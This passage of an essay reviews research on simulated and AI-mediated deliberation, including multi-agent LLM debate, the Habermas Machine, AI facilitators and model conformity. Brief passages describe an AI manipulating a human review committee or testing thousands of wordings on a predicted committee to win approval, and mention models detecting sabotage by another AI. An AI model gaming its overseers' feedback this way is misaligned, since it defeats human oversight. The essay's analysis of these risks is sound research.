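The proposal acknowledges several weaknesses. Most people would never take part, and the few whose deliberations the company records would strongly influence everything that follows. The outcome also depends heavily on the rule for combining views. When a decision goes wrong, engineers can read the transcript and adjust the system, but there is no person to hold responsible. A democratic process can also produce a silly result, as when the British public voted to name a research ship Boaty McBoatface. Language models carry stereotypes from their training data. Finally, Leike thought that the models of 2023 could not convincingly simulate people changing their minds over a difficult topic. The proposal depends on that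 ability, and researchers have since begun to compare simulated groups with real ones.

Leike presents the plan as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's idea, but the plan is much less ambitious. It aims to represent the values people have now. When those values change, the company records new deliberations and trains the model again, so moral progress happens only as fast as people make it. Better-educated simulated people would handle hard questions better, but education tends to change people's values, and Leike leaves open how a designer could educate them without changing their values.

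Most experiments cited for or against simulated deliberation skip the second and third steps of Leike's design. They prompt a general-purpose model to play a participant without showing it how that participant deliberates, so their failures are weaker evidence against his design than they may seem.

### Helping people deliberate instead of replacing them

Leike thought important decisions should always involve people, not simulations alone. In his example, a user could contest a chatbot's answer by pressing a button beside it. A simulated mini-public would then discuss whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the panel disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to a human reviewer.

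*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a similar distinction on principle. It argues that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just for the decisions they produce, so automating them destroys something valuable even if the decisions stay the same. It adds that people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences. The paper therefore argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but says they can be useful in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form groups around shared concerns.

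Simulated discussions can help people practise and prepare. A trainee facilitator could try to calm a simulated argument, then rerun it to see whether another approach works better. A real mini-public could start from a simulated list of options and objections, then add what the simulation missed. An official with two days to respond to something could at least learn which complaints to expect. In each case people still make the judgment, so a mistake in the simulation wastes some of their time or attention but does not determine the decision.

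The father's assistant could work this way too. It could tell him that a neighbour who works nights may resent the line about earplugs, and let him, rather than the panel, decide whether to post the message. A discussion that produced a good objection but a poor verdict would still be useful then. However, he uses an assistant to avoid thinking about every message, and he would soon turn it off if it consulted him about all of them.

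### Evidence that no single judge holds

A second argument for discussion is that a group may have enough evidence to reach the right verdict even when each member has too little. This argument doesn't depend on values changing.

Suppose the assistant asks its five judges how the building as a whole will take the message. All five know two points in its favour, which are that it apologises and that it explains. Each also knows one point against it:

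- The nurse knows that night workers can't use earplugs, because they would miss their alarms.
- The teacher knows that the neighbour who complained has tinnitus, which earplugs make worse.
- The caretaker knows that the same suggestion started a feud last year.
- The father of two knows that the neighbour has already tried earplugs.
- The student knows that people on his floor wear them and still wake up.

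If every point has the same weight, all five judges vote to post, because each sees two points for the message and one against it. But they all see the same two points for it and each sees a different point against it, so the panel as a whole has two points for and five against. No voting rule can recover this from five identical votes. Averaging ratings doesn't help either, because each judge sees a balance of +1 and so the average is +1, while the true balance is 2 − 5 = −3. Adding the five balances gives +5, which is even further off, because it counts the two shared points five times.

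A discussion in which each judge states their own point would reverse the verdict. The judges would have to share the points themselves, because learning only how the others voted would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Human groups are often bad at pooling what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. Most groups chose him when every member received all the evidence. But when Stasser and Titus divided his merits among the members, so that each saw only a few, most groups chose someone else, even though the members together still had all the information they needed.

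Part of the reason may be that a point has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a point has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a point that all five neighbours know will come up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a point that only one of them knows. The group then spends much of its time on what everyone already knew. A program can counteract this more easily than a human chair can, for instance by requiring each judge to give a reason that nobody has mentioned.

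The personas of modelled judges determine whether the judges have different information to pool. Five judges that run on one model, each with one line of demographics, draw on roughly the same information. A persona can still affect which parts of it come up, since a model answering as a night nurse is more likely to mention alarms. But the argument for pooling applies best when the personas contain private facts, as those built from two-hour interviews do.

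### What human groups gain by talking

Stasser and Titus designed their task so that groups would struggle. Discussion has done much better on ordinary estimation questions. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 5,180 people in an auditorium. A speaker asked eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave everyone 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone.

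The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the four control questions, which the groups did not discuss, second answers improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so the benefit came from the discussion and not from a second attempt.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which Zurich students who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers without becoming more accurate as a group. Those students exchanged only numbers, while the people in the auditorium could give reasons. Estimates within each group of five also converged, but on an answer less biased than the average of the group's first guesses. The groups' answers moved further apart from one another, so averaging across groups could still benefit from their diversity.

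To test whether the groups had only found a better way to combine their numbers, Navajas and colleagues simulated seven rules for doing so, including taking the median, weighting guesses by confidence, and following whoever seemed most expert. The real groups were more accurate than any of the seven. In a follow-up laboratory study, 100 participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done, at 7.7 out of 10 on average.

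However, the auditorium result gives less support for discussion within a single panel of five. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten independent ones. Discussion had an advantage only when the answers of three or more groups were combined.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, found that discussion also helped single groups. They repeated the experiment with 500 people in online chatrooms of four. On a scale that makes errors comparable across questions, the mean error was 1.18 for the average of a group's first guesses and 0.72 for its agreed answer.

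The researchers used the written record of the chats to see how each group had reached its answer. Some groups swapped guesses and settled on a number in between. Others broke the question into parts. They might reason that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building, that a storey is about 3.5 metres, and that the tower is therefore about 350 metres tall. Groups that relied more on this second method made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a further experiment with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down outperformed groups told to combine their guesses. In another, with 160 people, the method helped more when people used it together than when they used it alone.

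These results support discussions in which people build a new line of reasoning over ones in which they bargain between existing positions. Neighbours could do something similar with the earplug message by asking who will read it, which of those readers are losing sleep, and what each could do about it. But they can't multiply their answers together, as they can with storeys and metres, and they have no measured answer to check their reasoning against.

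### Three models in a chat room

Researchers began testing the same idea on language models before most of this evidence on chats existed. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues tested multi-agent debate and reported better reasoning and fewer factual mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits them with proposing the method and describes its many later applications, as well as later doubts about whether the debate itself caused the gains. Their models are long out of date, and the equal-cost comparisons with voting have superseded their result.

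The strongest recent evidence for discussion comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They took a three-stage procedure they had used with people and ran it on three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-nano from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google.

1. Each model answers alone and writes a short justification.
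2. One copy of each model joins a simulated chat room. It sees its own first answer and justification, but learns the others' views only from what they write. The models speak in random order for up to ten rounds and try to agree on an answer. The instructions keep messages to about seven words, as in the human chats.
3. Each model reads the whole conversation and privately answers again. It can keep its first answer, adopt the group's, or give a new one.

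In the first task, the models estimated from photographs how many plastic disks a jar held. The true number ranged from 38 to 589. The study measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so guessing double the true number and guessing half of it count as equally wrong. The right-hand column converts each error into the factor by which a typical answer was too high or too low.

| Answer | Mean squared error (log scale) | Typical miss |
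|---|---|---|
| One model's first answer | 0.230 | 3.0 times too high or too low |
| Average of a group's three first answers | 0.195 | 2.8 times |
| Answer the group agreed on | 0.164 | 2.5 times |
| One model's private answer afterwards | 0.159 | 2.5 times |

Discussion reduced the error further, by about as much as averaging had. One model answering alone after the discussion did better than the average of three before it. But the models were still bad at the task, with final answers typically off by a factor of two and a half.

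Another condition tested whether discussion improved accuracy more than exchanging estimates alone. Each model received the other two models' first estimates and revised its own without discussion. The revised estimates were more accurate than the first ones, but groups that discussed the question were more accurate still. The difference was modest, and the models in those groups also had many more turns to reconsider. A better control would have given the models that only exchanged estimates as many chances to revise.

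The peer-review task is closer to a question of values, because the models' ratings were compared with human decisions. The models rated 100 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which had accepted half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Group ratings predicted these decisions slightly better than the average of the same three models' first ratings.

The models estimated probabilities for 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup before the events took place. Forecasts made after group discussion beat the average of separate forecasts on 31 of the 44. The group forecasts were also about as accurate as prices on Polymarket, a betting market. Its traders knew about injuries and recent results, while the models had only the names of the teams. The separate forecasts were only slightly less accurate than the market, so discussion accounts for a small part of the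 groups' accuracy. Discussion also made groups of models better at spotting sabotage by another AI system.

### Copies gain nothing, and the best member may do better alone

The benefit disappeared when every member of a group was a copy of the same model. On the jar task, groups of three Claudes, three GPTs or three Geminis did no better by talking than by averaging their first answers, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by between four and six to one. Copies showed no clear gain from discussion on the peer reviews either. This agrees with the martingale result of Choi and colleagues, which predicts no average gain when identical agents exchange answers.

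This result is bad news for the panel of neighbours if all five run on one model. Their personas differ, but the study used no personas, so it can't show whether different life stories make two copies of a model different enough to learn from each other. The designer of a simulated discussion should test that before paying for one. It would be safer to run the nurse and the caretaker on models from different companies.

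The average of a single model's first answers could also be more accurate than the answer a mixed group agreed on. This was true of Gemini on the jars and football, and of Claude on peer review. A designer who knew the best model in advance would do better to poll it alone. But the best model on one task could be the worst on another, and nobody could have known the ranking beforehand. For the earplug message, the designer might not know the ranking even afterwards.

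Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas used more computing for discussion than for separate voting. They compared, for example, 12 group answers with 36 separate ones, which equalises only the number of judges. Each group of three first gave three separate answers, then made three more model calls for every round of discussion, up to 30 in all. The study has no condition in which the separate voters use those extra calls to give more answers.

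More answers from the same three models might not have closed the gap. After each model has answered the same question 12 times, averaging has removed most of its random variation, and most of the remaining error would recur in further answers. This is an inference, however, and in the equal-cost comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams did slightly worse when they debated than when they voted separately. Those teams had to choose or calculate a fixed answer, while the chat-room groups could settle on any number or rating, which may leave more room for compromise.

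It is also unclear what the models learned from each other, since a seven-word message has room for a number and a hint of a reason ("coin looks small, so maybe 300") but hardly for an argument. The groups almost always reached agreement, as instructed, and on peer review the models' private ratings afterwards mostly repeated the agreed one. The agreed answers were better on average, but the scores don't show whether the models reached them through good reasons or something else, such as a confident tone.

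### When debate can beat a majority vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, give a mathematical account of how exchanging reasons could make debate more accurate than voting. Their judges debate until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. If they still disagree, the majority decides. According to their theorem, under certain conditions the final answer is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first answers.

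The conditions concern what the paper calls latent concepts, which are different ways of understanding a question. One judge may think the earplug question is about politeness, while another may think it is about whether tired people will feel that the father is telling them to put up with the noise. The theorem assumes the following:

- One reading is the true one, and a judge who adopts it is more likely to answer correctly than a judge who adopts any other.
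- The question as worded is more probable under the true reading than under any other.
- No judge rules out any reading completely at the start.
- Once the reading is fixed, what a judge writes depends only on that reading and on the judge, and the judges' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first response is more probable under the true reading than under any other. This is the seed from which the others can learn.

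Judges then update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a reading by how much better each response fits it. Suppose the true reading is the one about tired people, but a judge who has seen only the question thinks politeness three times as likely. Two others write bland approvals, each 1.5 times as probable under the politeness reading. The nurse writes about her alarm, which is ten times as probable under the true one. The odds on the true reading are now

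1/3 × 1/1.5 × 1/1.5 × 10 ≈ 1.5

so the judge's belief in it has risen from 25% to 60%. A majority vote would have counted the nurse as one voice against two. In the model of Choi and colleagues, every answer that an agent reads moves its belief by the same amount, while here a telling response moves it further than a vague one.

In this calculation, the outcome depends on the size of that advantage. If the nurse had put her point so vaguely that it was only twice as probable under the true reading, the belief would have ended at 23%, slightly lower than it began. The listed conditions require a seed but set no minimum for its strength. The independence condition is also hard to satisfy, because language models often copy one another and share strong biases. Hu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may fail in either case.

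Their experiments are consistent with a theorem that debate can beat a vote, but they don't show that it reliably does. Seven copies of a model judged answers or solved problems on six tests, with up to ten rounds of debate. Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 pairings of a model with a test, lost in 6 and tied in 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six tests, by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 8 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most of the differences were small enough to be chance, and debate again used many more model calls than the vote.

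When seven judges compared pairs of answers in a test, the number who were correct at first varied widely from pair to pair. After two rounds of debate, the judges were usually all correct or all wrong. An assistant that reads only the final votes would see near-unanimity whether the judges were right or wrong, and would lose the warning of a split vote.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the theorem and the martingale result are compatible because they describe different situations. Discussion neither helps nor hurts on average when the agents are alike and all read each other's responses, but it can spread a recognisably better response when one agent has one. They conclude that a system should start a discussion only when it is likely to help. In their design, one leading model answers first and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggest it was unsure.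 This design scored as well as full multi-agent methods while generating only about 1.3 times as much text as a single model.

All of this assumes that one reading of the question is correct. But neighbours can also disagree because they want different things. If the nurse wants to sleep and the father of two wants the group chat to stay friendly, neither has misread the question, so neither has part of a right answer to pass on. The reason to let them talk is then Leike's, that they may find a reply both can accept. A test that scores answers against a key can't measure how often that happens.

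## The case for asking real people, with an AI as mediator

A simulation may misrepresent how real neighbours think, whether the simulated neighbours vote separately or talk first. The alternative is to ask the real neighbours and use AI only to help them find a position they can accept. Their time is valuable, so the case for asking them depends partly on how good simulations could become.

### Could an AI predict the committee?

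*Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is about using AI to help people oversee AI systems, even ones that surpass people at some tasks. Bridgers and colleagues wrote that people would have to keep confirming that such systems act on human values, because an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. An argument followed about whether a committee of real people would still need to meet if an AI could predict exactly what they would decide.

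Their claim rests on the definition that a value is a human value only if people hold it. An action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions, therefore can't be in line with human values. Sophie Bridgers, replying to comments for the group, accepted that people often misjudge their own values. She proposed better conditions for judging them, such as deliberation, participants from varied cultures, and AI help in countering biases. A group writing principles for an AI to follow might debate a series of questions and let the AI draft the principles from their answers. They would then criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted one another.

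A commenter named Charlie agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but not that they have to meet. He argued that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, so an AI that could predict the committee's response accurately could use the prediction as feedback instead of holding the meeting. He also doubted that better conditions would make people more accurate, since their conclusions depend on what they happen to read and how someone frames the arguments. He thought an AI could manipulate a real committee more easily than a predicted one.

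Bridgers replied that someone would have to consult real people to find out whether the predictions were accurate. She accepted that if they were, people could do less from then on, though values change and a system may behave differently in use than in testing.

So the disagreement is largely about how often to ask real people. Charlie's argument holds only if the predictions are accurate, and current ones fall well short, as Peng and colleagues found when they tested modelled judges on new studies. Predictions are also hardest to check on completely new questions, where checking matters most, because there are no past verdicts to compare them with. The father's assistant, by contrast, can compare its predictions with how neighbours took last year's messages.

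A predicted committee can also be manipulated. Nobody can bribe it, but an AI could test ten thousand wordings of a proposal on it and keep the one that won approval. An AI couldn't do this with real people, because they would lose patience after three or four.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The leading example of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built and tested at Google DeepMind (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works as a caucus mediator, which means it collects each party's views privately before proposing something to all of them.

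Suppose that five real neighbours want a common position on noise at night.

1. Each neighbour has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the experiments, these averaged 65 words.
2. A large language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads one neighbour's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that neighbour would agree with it. After all 80 pairings, the program has a predicted ranking of the candidates for each neighbour.
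4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The neighbours rate and rank these, and the same voting rule picks one from their real rankings.
6. Each neighbour privately writes a critique of that statement. The first model drafts revisions that take the critiques into account, the program holds the predicted election again, and the neighbours rank the results.
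7. Finally, the neighbours say whether they prefer the winning statement from before the critiques or the one from after.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The second model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred statement. It gives each statement a score for each person. If *a* and *b* are the scores of two statements, then the chance that the person prefers the first is

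1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, must handle near-duplicates, because a language model that writes 16 drafts will often repeat itself. Suppose three drafts propose quiet hours in slightly different words and a fourth proposes carpets in every flat. The nurse, the teacher and the caretaker each rank a different quiet-hours draft first and carpets last, while the father of two and the student rank carpets first. If only first choices counted, carpets would win with two votes, since each quiet-hours draft would get one. The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time, so every quiet-hours draft beats carpets by three to two and one of them wins. If drafts beat each other in a circle, the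 method follows chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a separate vote among modelled people. Like any such panel, it can make shared errors, because one model predicts all five neighbours and may overrate smooth wording for all of them. In a simulated panel this vote would be the verdict, but here it only decides which drafts the real neighbours read. They can still rank a draft low or explain what is wrong with it.

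*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the predicted vote contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The small second model also did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model of the time, mainly because it had been trained on people's actual preferences.

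However, the real neighbours can directly correct the model only when it wrongly expects them to like a draft, because they never see the drafts it expects them to dislike. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that such a model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Drafts that would have suited those people might then never reach the ballot, and they could object only by writing a critique.

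### An earlier version that averaged

The Habermas Machine grew out of a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested with 3,211 people in the UK. It too produced 16 candidates and predicted how far each participant would agree with each one. But it treated the predictions as amounts that it could add and compare across people, and chose the candidate with the highest group welfare:

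W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

Here *u* is each person's predicted agreement, *n* is the number of people, and α sets how much inequality matters. The formula gives the plain average at α = 0 and approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person as α grows.

Suppose one draft would score 6 with four neighbours and 2 with the nurse, while another would score 5 with everyone. A designer who sets α at zero would choose the first because its average is higher, 5.2 to 5, while one who cares most about the unhappiest person would choose the second. But Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average or lowest agreement.

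People preferred the system's statements to those of prompted language models more than 70% of the time. They preferred them to the best participant-written opinion more than 65% of the time. In another test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement, so the statements depended on what each person had written.

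The move to rankings avoided the doubtful assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and gave people less reason to exaggerate. But rankings omit how strongly people feel. A nurse who can't sleep and a student who mildly dislikes a phrase count equally if they both rank the same draft last.

### What people made of the statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length.

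That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the system would compare with a professional. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs', but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's larger advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people took several minutes.

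The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68% of comparisons. They might have preferred it only because they had put in more work by then. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the system that received the critiques with statements from a version that didn't. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

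Participants' views also moved closer together. They rated their position on every question before and after each session. A group's agreement score was the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a four-to-one split scored 60 and a three-to-two split scored 20. Across the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Still, participants reported after 60.3% of rounds that their view was the same.

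Reading other people's views doesn't seem to explain the shift, because agreement did not rise among a further 372 participants who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so having a joint text to consider appears to matter, whoever writes it.

It is harder to tell whether people moved because the text persuaded them or because it represented the group. Those who saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, which counts against a simple effect of exposure. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure. But people don't always notice when they conform, and they can infer roughly where the others stand from a statement presented as the group's.

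To see how much minorities influenced the text, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated what weights on the majority and minority opinions would put the statement where it was. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave dissenters somewhat more influence than their numbers alone would. But the measure captures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could drop the nurse's reason for wanting quiet and keep the same score.

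People's own positions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the smaller side grew in 20 to 26%.

### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most of these participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more realistic test, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, with help from the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that has run citizens' assemblies. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. They heard no expert evidence, which a full assembly would normally include.

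Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. On five of the nine questions, there was also some evidence that opinion across all the groups moved in one direction. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57%, so not all the movement was towards the left. Views on Brexit did not change.

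A political bias in the model could have caused such shifts, but the researchers found no significant link between the political lean of a group's statements and the direction in which its members moved. That makes a large bias less likely, but with only about 125 group discussions, they could have missed a small one. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, so some of the change may have come from thinking about a topic such as prisons for an hour.

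### An AI in the room, and an AI beforehand

The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart. Two experiments from 2026 let them talk and gave the AI other work to do.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put an AI facilitator into live text chats. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their decisions helped determine where a real $7,200 went. In the main study, which had 675 participants, each group held one discussion with a facilitator that summarised, one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles and asked questions, and one with no facilitator. A smaller study, with 204 participants, compared three fast, inexpensive models.

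Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. It had little room to rise, because groups already had a median score of 91 out of 100 after their first discussion, and the rules gave more weight to groups that agreed. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but people's turns were no more evenly distributed than without one. The summariser wrote 186 words per discussion on average, while the three people wrote 128 between them.

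The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues had not designed the study to test this, so the exact figures are uncertain. They suggest, based on the transcripts, that a facilitator could turn one person's unusual proposal into a reference point for everyone just by repeating it neatly. Participants in a live chat don't vote on what the facilitator writes, whereas those using the Habermas Machine rank and critique its statements.

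The other experiment used AI only before the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three contested policies, such as live facial recognition by police. Before talking, one set of participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Another set answered similar questions in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

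Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on an index of discussion quality, based on how well members gave reasons, respected counterarguments and sought consensus. About 62% of them scored above the typical video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Answering the questions in writing did not detectably improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

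People's views moved by about three-quarters of a point in total on a seven-point scale in all three conditions, but those who had used the chatbot made more of the change before the discussion began. They also felt more empathy for opponents than those who had reflected in writing, but most such differences between conditions had faded after the discussion. One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, served as the chatbot and scored the discussions. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages, but its scores may still favour the kind of argument the chatbot had encouraged.

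If the neighbours are going to meet anyway, this design has an advantage over an AI mediator, because the nurse and the student would still have to answer each other and no AI would draft the result.

### Is agreement the right aim?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several critics who say the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. One, Volpe, argues that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise approval may undermine people's ability to work out their views for themselves. Agreement can also be shallow if it leaves out whatever divides people.

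An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from their older system's output shows how that can happen. Three people gave their opinions on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One said yes, one wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and one was mostly content. The model's statement began by describing current limits as appropriate, then called for stricter enforcement and for education about fuel and pollution. It left out the demand for lower limits, which two of the three had made in some form. In the Habermas Machine, they could at least have objected in the critique round.

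Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that the term "common ground" comes from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. Common ground could be a list of shared values, or a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. People might even disagree with a result but accept it because the process was fair. For the neighbours, "we want quiet after eleven but disagree about whether that applies to babies" would count as a success.

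This is a sensible aim, but the system doesn't pursue it directly. Its second model learned which statements people rank highly, so it will favour a clear account of a dispute over a vague sentence only if people do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves worry that, in large groups, maximising endorsement could produce short, bland statements. A better test of common ground might be to ask participants both whether they agree with the statement and whether it describes their disagreement correctly.

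A second criticism is that the participants never talk to one another. The student can read in a group statement that some residents work nights, but he can't ask the nurse about it, and she can't see whether he has understood. Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer that privacy spares people the pressure to say what others will approve of, so they may be more open about their feelings. They concede that it does little to build trust or empathy, and say nobody yet knows whether people need these to reach a good proposal or to be willing to live with it. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. How much this matters probably depends on whether the participants will keep seeing each other afterwards, as neighbours in one building will and strangers advising on a national policy may not.

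The third criticism is that the design contains hidden choices. Palomo Hernández, another critic whom Zaghouani discusses, points out that the training data, the objective and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The questions can too. In the DeepMind experiments, a language model wrote them from 175 examples, and the researchers screened them. In a similar effort in 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found shared and largely unspoken assumptions in that programme. They suggest that other approaches may have to come from outside the industry.

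Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that a separate voting rule makes one such choice visible and adjustable, so a group could give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing participants the rankings that the model predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. The nurse could then see that the model predicted she would like the carpets, and correct it. This would solve much of the problem caused by drafts that participants never get to vote on, but it wouldn't settle who gets to choose the voting rule.

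Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the people whose views shaped it. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, so the system would also remove one person's contribution, rewrite the clause, and check what changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. They would normally have up to three challenges a round, and people from small groups would have more. Nothing would count as the group's position until people had approved it.

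### Fifteen minutes a question

The neighbours' time is the main expense. In the Habermas Machine, five people each spend 15 minutes on a question, which costs about £19 at £15 an hour, the average rate that Bakker and colleagues paid. Their whole study cost about £46,000. The virtual citizens' assembly took 600 hours of people's time for nine questions, which would cost £1,000 a question at the same rate, not counting recruitment or staff.

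A simulated panel is far cheaper. Five separate ratings take five model calls, and the three-round discussion described earlier takes 35. With short personas, either would usually cost well under a pound and finish within a few minutes. If a company needed a million verdicts to train a model, using groups of five real people would take 1.25 million hours and cost nearly £19 million.

AI mediation is quick compared with other ways of consulting people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other experts all had a say, and the result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. An AI can't speed up the medical research or the politics, but it could shorten the time spent reading everybody's comments and drafting a compromise.

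An AI mediator might also allow many more people to take part. The experiments used groups of up to five, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, which is easier than checking whether one text fairly represents a thousand opinions. Nobody has shown that this works, and it could exclude the views of minorities who are spread thinly across the tables. If two people at every table work nights and each table's statement leaves out their views, the views of 200 people will be missing from the second stage.

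The DeepMind participants had little reason to misstate their views, but outside an experiment, a resident who wants total silence might demand more than she expects to get, to pull the compromise her way. The system also doesn't check facts, so a false belief that several people share can end up in the statement. People have more experience with AI that manages a discussion without drafting its result. Stanford University has an online platform for deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample of people before and after an informed discussion. In a 2023 study of the platform, participants rated AI-run discussions about as highly as human-run ones on several measures.

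Tessler, Evans and colleagues name neighbourhood associations among the most practical places to start. Residents of the father's building could spend fifteen minutes discussing what they may expect of one another at night, since the answer would apply to dozens of later messages. They could not spend that long on every message, and asking five neighbours to rank drafts of the reply about earplugs would expose them to the very line that would annoy them.

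## Whether models change their votes for reasons or under pressure

The father's assistant would have to rely on the simulated neighbours for most messages. When they discussed the earplug message, the student and the caretaker changed sides after the nurse mentioned her alarm. This made the panel more united, but the second vote is better informed than the first only if her point convinced them and they weren't merely conforming.

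Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence when they go along to be accepted. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, point out that tests with correct answers make the two hard to tell apart, since following a group can be a sensible way to get the answer right. A designer only needs to know whether right answers spread through a panel more easily than wrong ones, not whether a language model has anything like a wish to be accepted.

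### Counting changes in both directions

In the usual experiment, a model answers a question alone, reads several peers' answers, and answers again. The experimenters normally script the peers' answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) describes the result with two rates. The harmful revision rate is the share of right first answers that the model abandons, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects. Experimenters also need to know how often the model changes its answer when they just ask again, because otherwise they could mistake ordinary instability for the peers' influence.

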